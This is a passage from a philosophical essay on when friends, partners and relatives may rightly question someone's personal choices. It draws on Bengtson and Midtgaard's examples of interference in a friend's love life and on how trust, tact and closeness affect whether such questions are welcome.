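In one of Bengtson and Midtgaard's own examples, a woman keeps falling for "bad boys" who break her heart, and she often discusses this with a close friend. The friend then intercepts a message from another such man. Bengtson and Midtgaard imagine that the woman would be grateful for the conversations but furious about the message, and might feel that her friend had betrayed her trust. The friendship allows the friend to discuss the woman's love life but not to interfere in it. Similarly, the drummer may ask Liam whether his fiancé minds him going out, but she may not delete the fiancé's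 texts.

The woman in this example brings up the subject herself, but Liam may not. Someone close to him can prepare for this by asking, long before he is engaged to anyone, whether he would want to know if she had doubts about a partner. If he says yes, she can rely on his answer instead of guessing what their friendship permits. Bengtson and Midtgaard think even interception would be easier to justify if the woman had asked her friend to stop her before she got too involved.

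Some of their worries also apply to questioning. Tsai has argued that people can show distrust while offering only good reasons, and distrust from a friend may hurt more. He contrasts an official saying that Americans should save more money with a partner or an in-law saying "you need to save more". If a stranger on a train tells Liam that his fiancé sounds controlling, he can soon forget it, but he can't if it comes from his best friend, who will be at the wedding. So closeness can make a mistaken question more harmful in some ways and less harmful in others, and which effect is larger depends on the friendship.

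The message a question sends can also depend on more than the two people involved. Bengtson and Midtgaard describe a man who tries to reduce his partner's working hours because he fears she will burn out. Given the history of sexism, his action may suggest that women should not spend too much time away from home, even if he doesn't believe this. A woman who asked the partner about her hours might not give this impression. To raise the subject, he could say which signs of exhaustion have worried him and offer to do more of the housework.

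People whose lives are intertwined have a further reason to speak, because they may be suffering too. If a father is hardly ever at home, his wife can complain after one missed birthday that he is neglecting the children. She needs to know more before she tells him that he would be happier if he worked less. Both may be justified, but she should not present the first as if it were only for his own good. He might reasonably resent that, and he would be less likely to believe her when she really was thinking of him.

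Closeness alone therefore does little to lower the threshold for questioning. Trust, tact and a history of frank conversation can lower it a lot, and close friends are more likely than strangers to have them. Jane's dentist might still ask about her writing if she had been telling him about it for years, while a brother who has mocked every book she wrote should probably leave the subject alone.

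Bengtson and Midtgaard's point about dividing responsibility also applies here. If all five members of the band dislike Liam's fiancé and each asks him about the engagement in the same week, he will feel ganged up on, however gently they ask. They would do better to leave it to the one he trusts most, who may not be the one who has known him longest.
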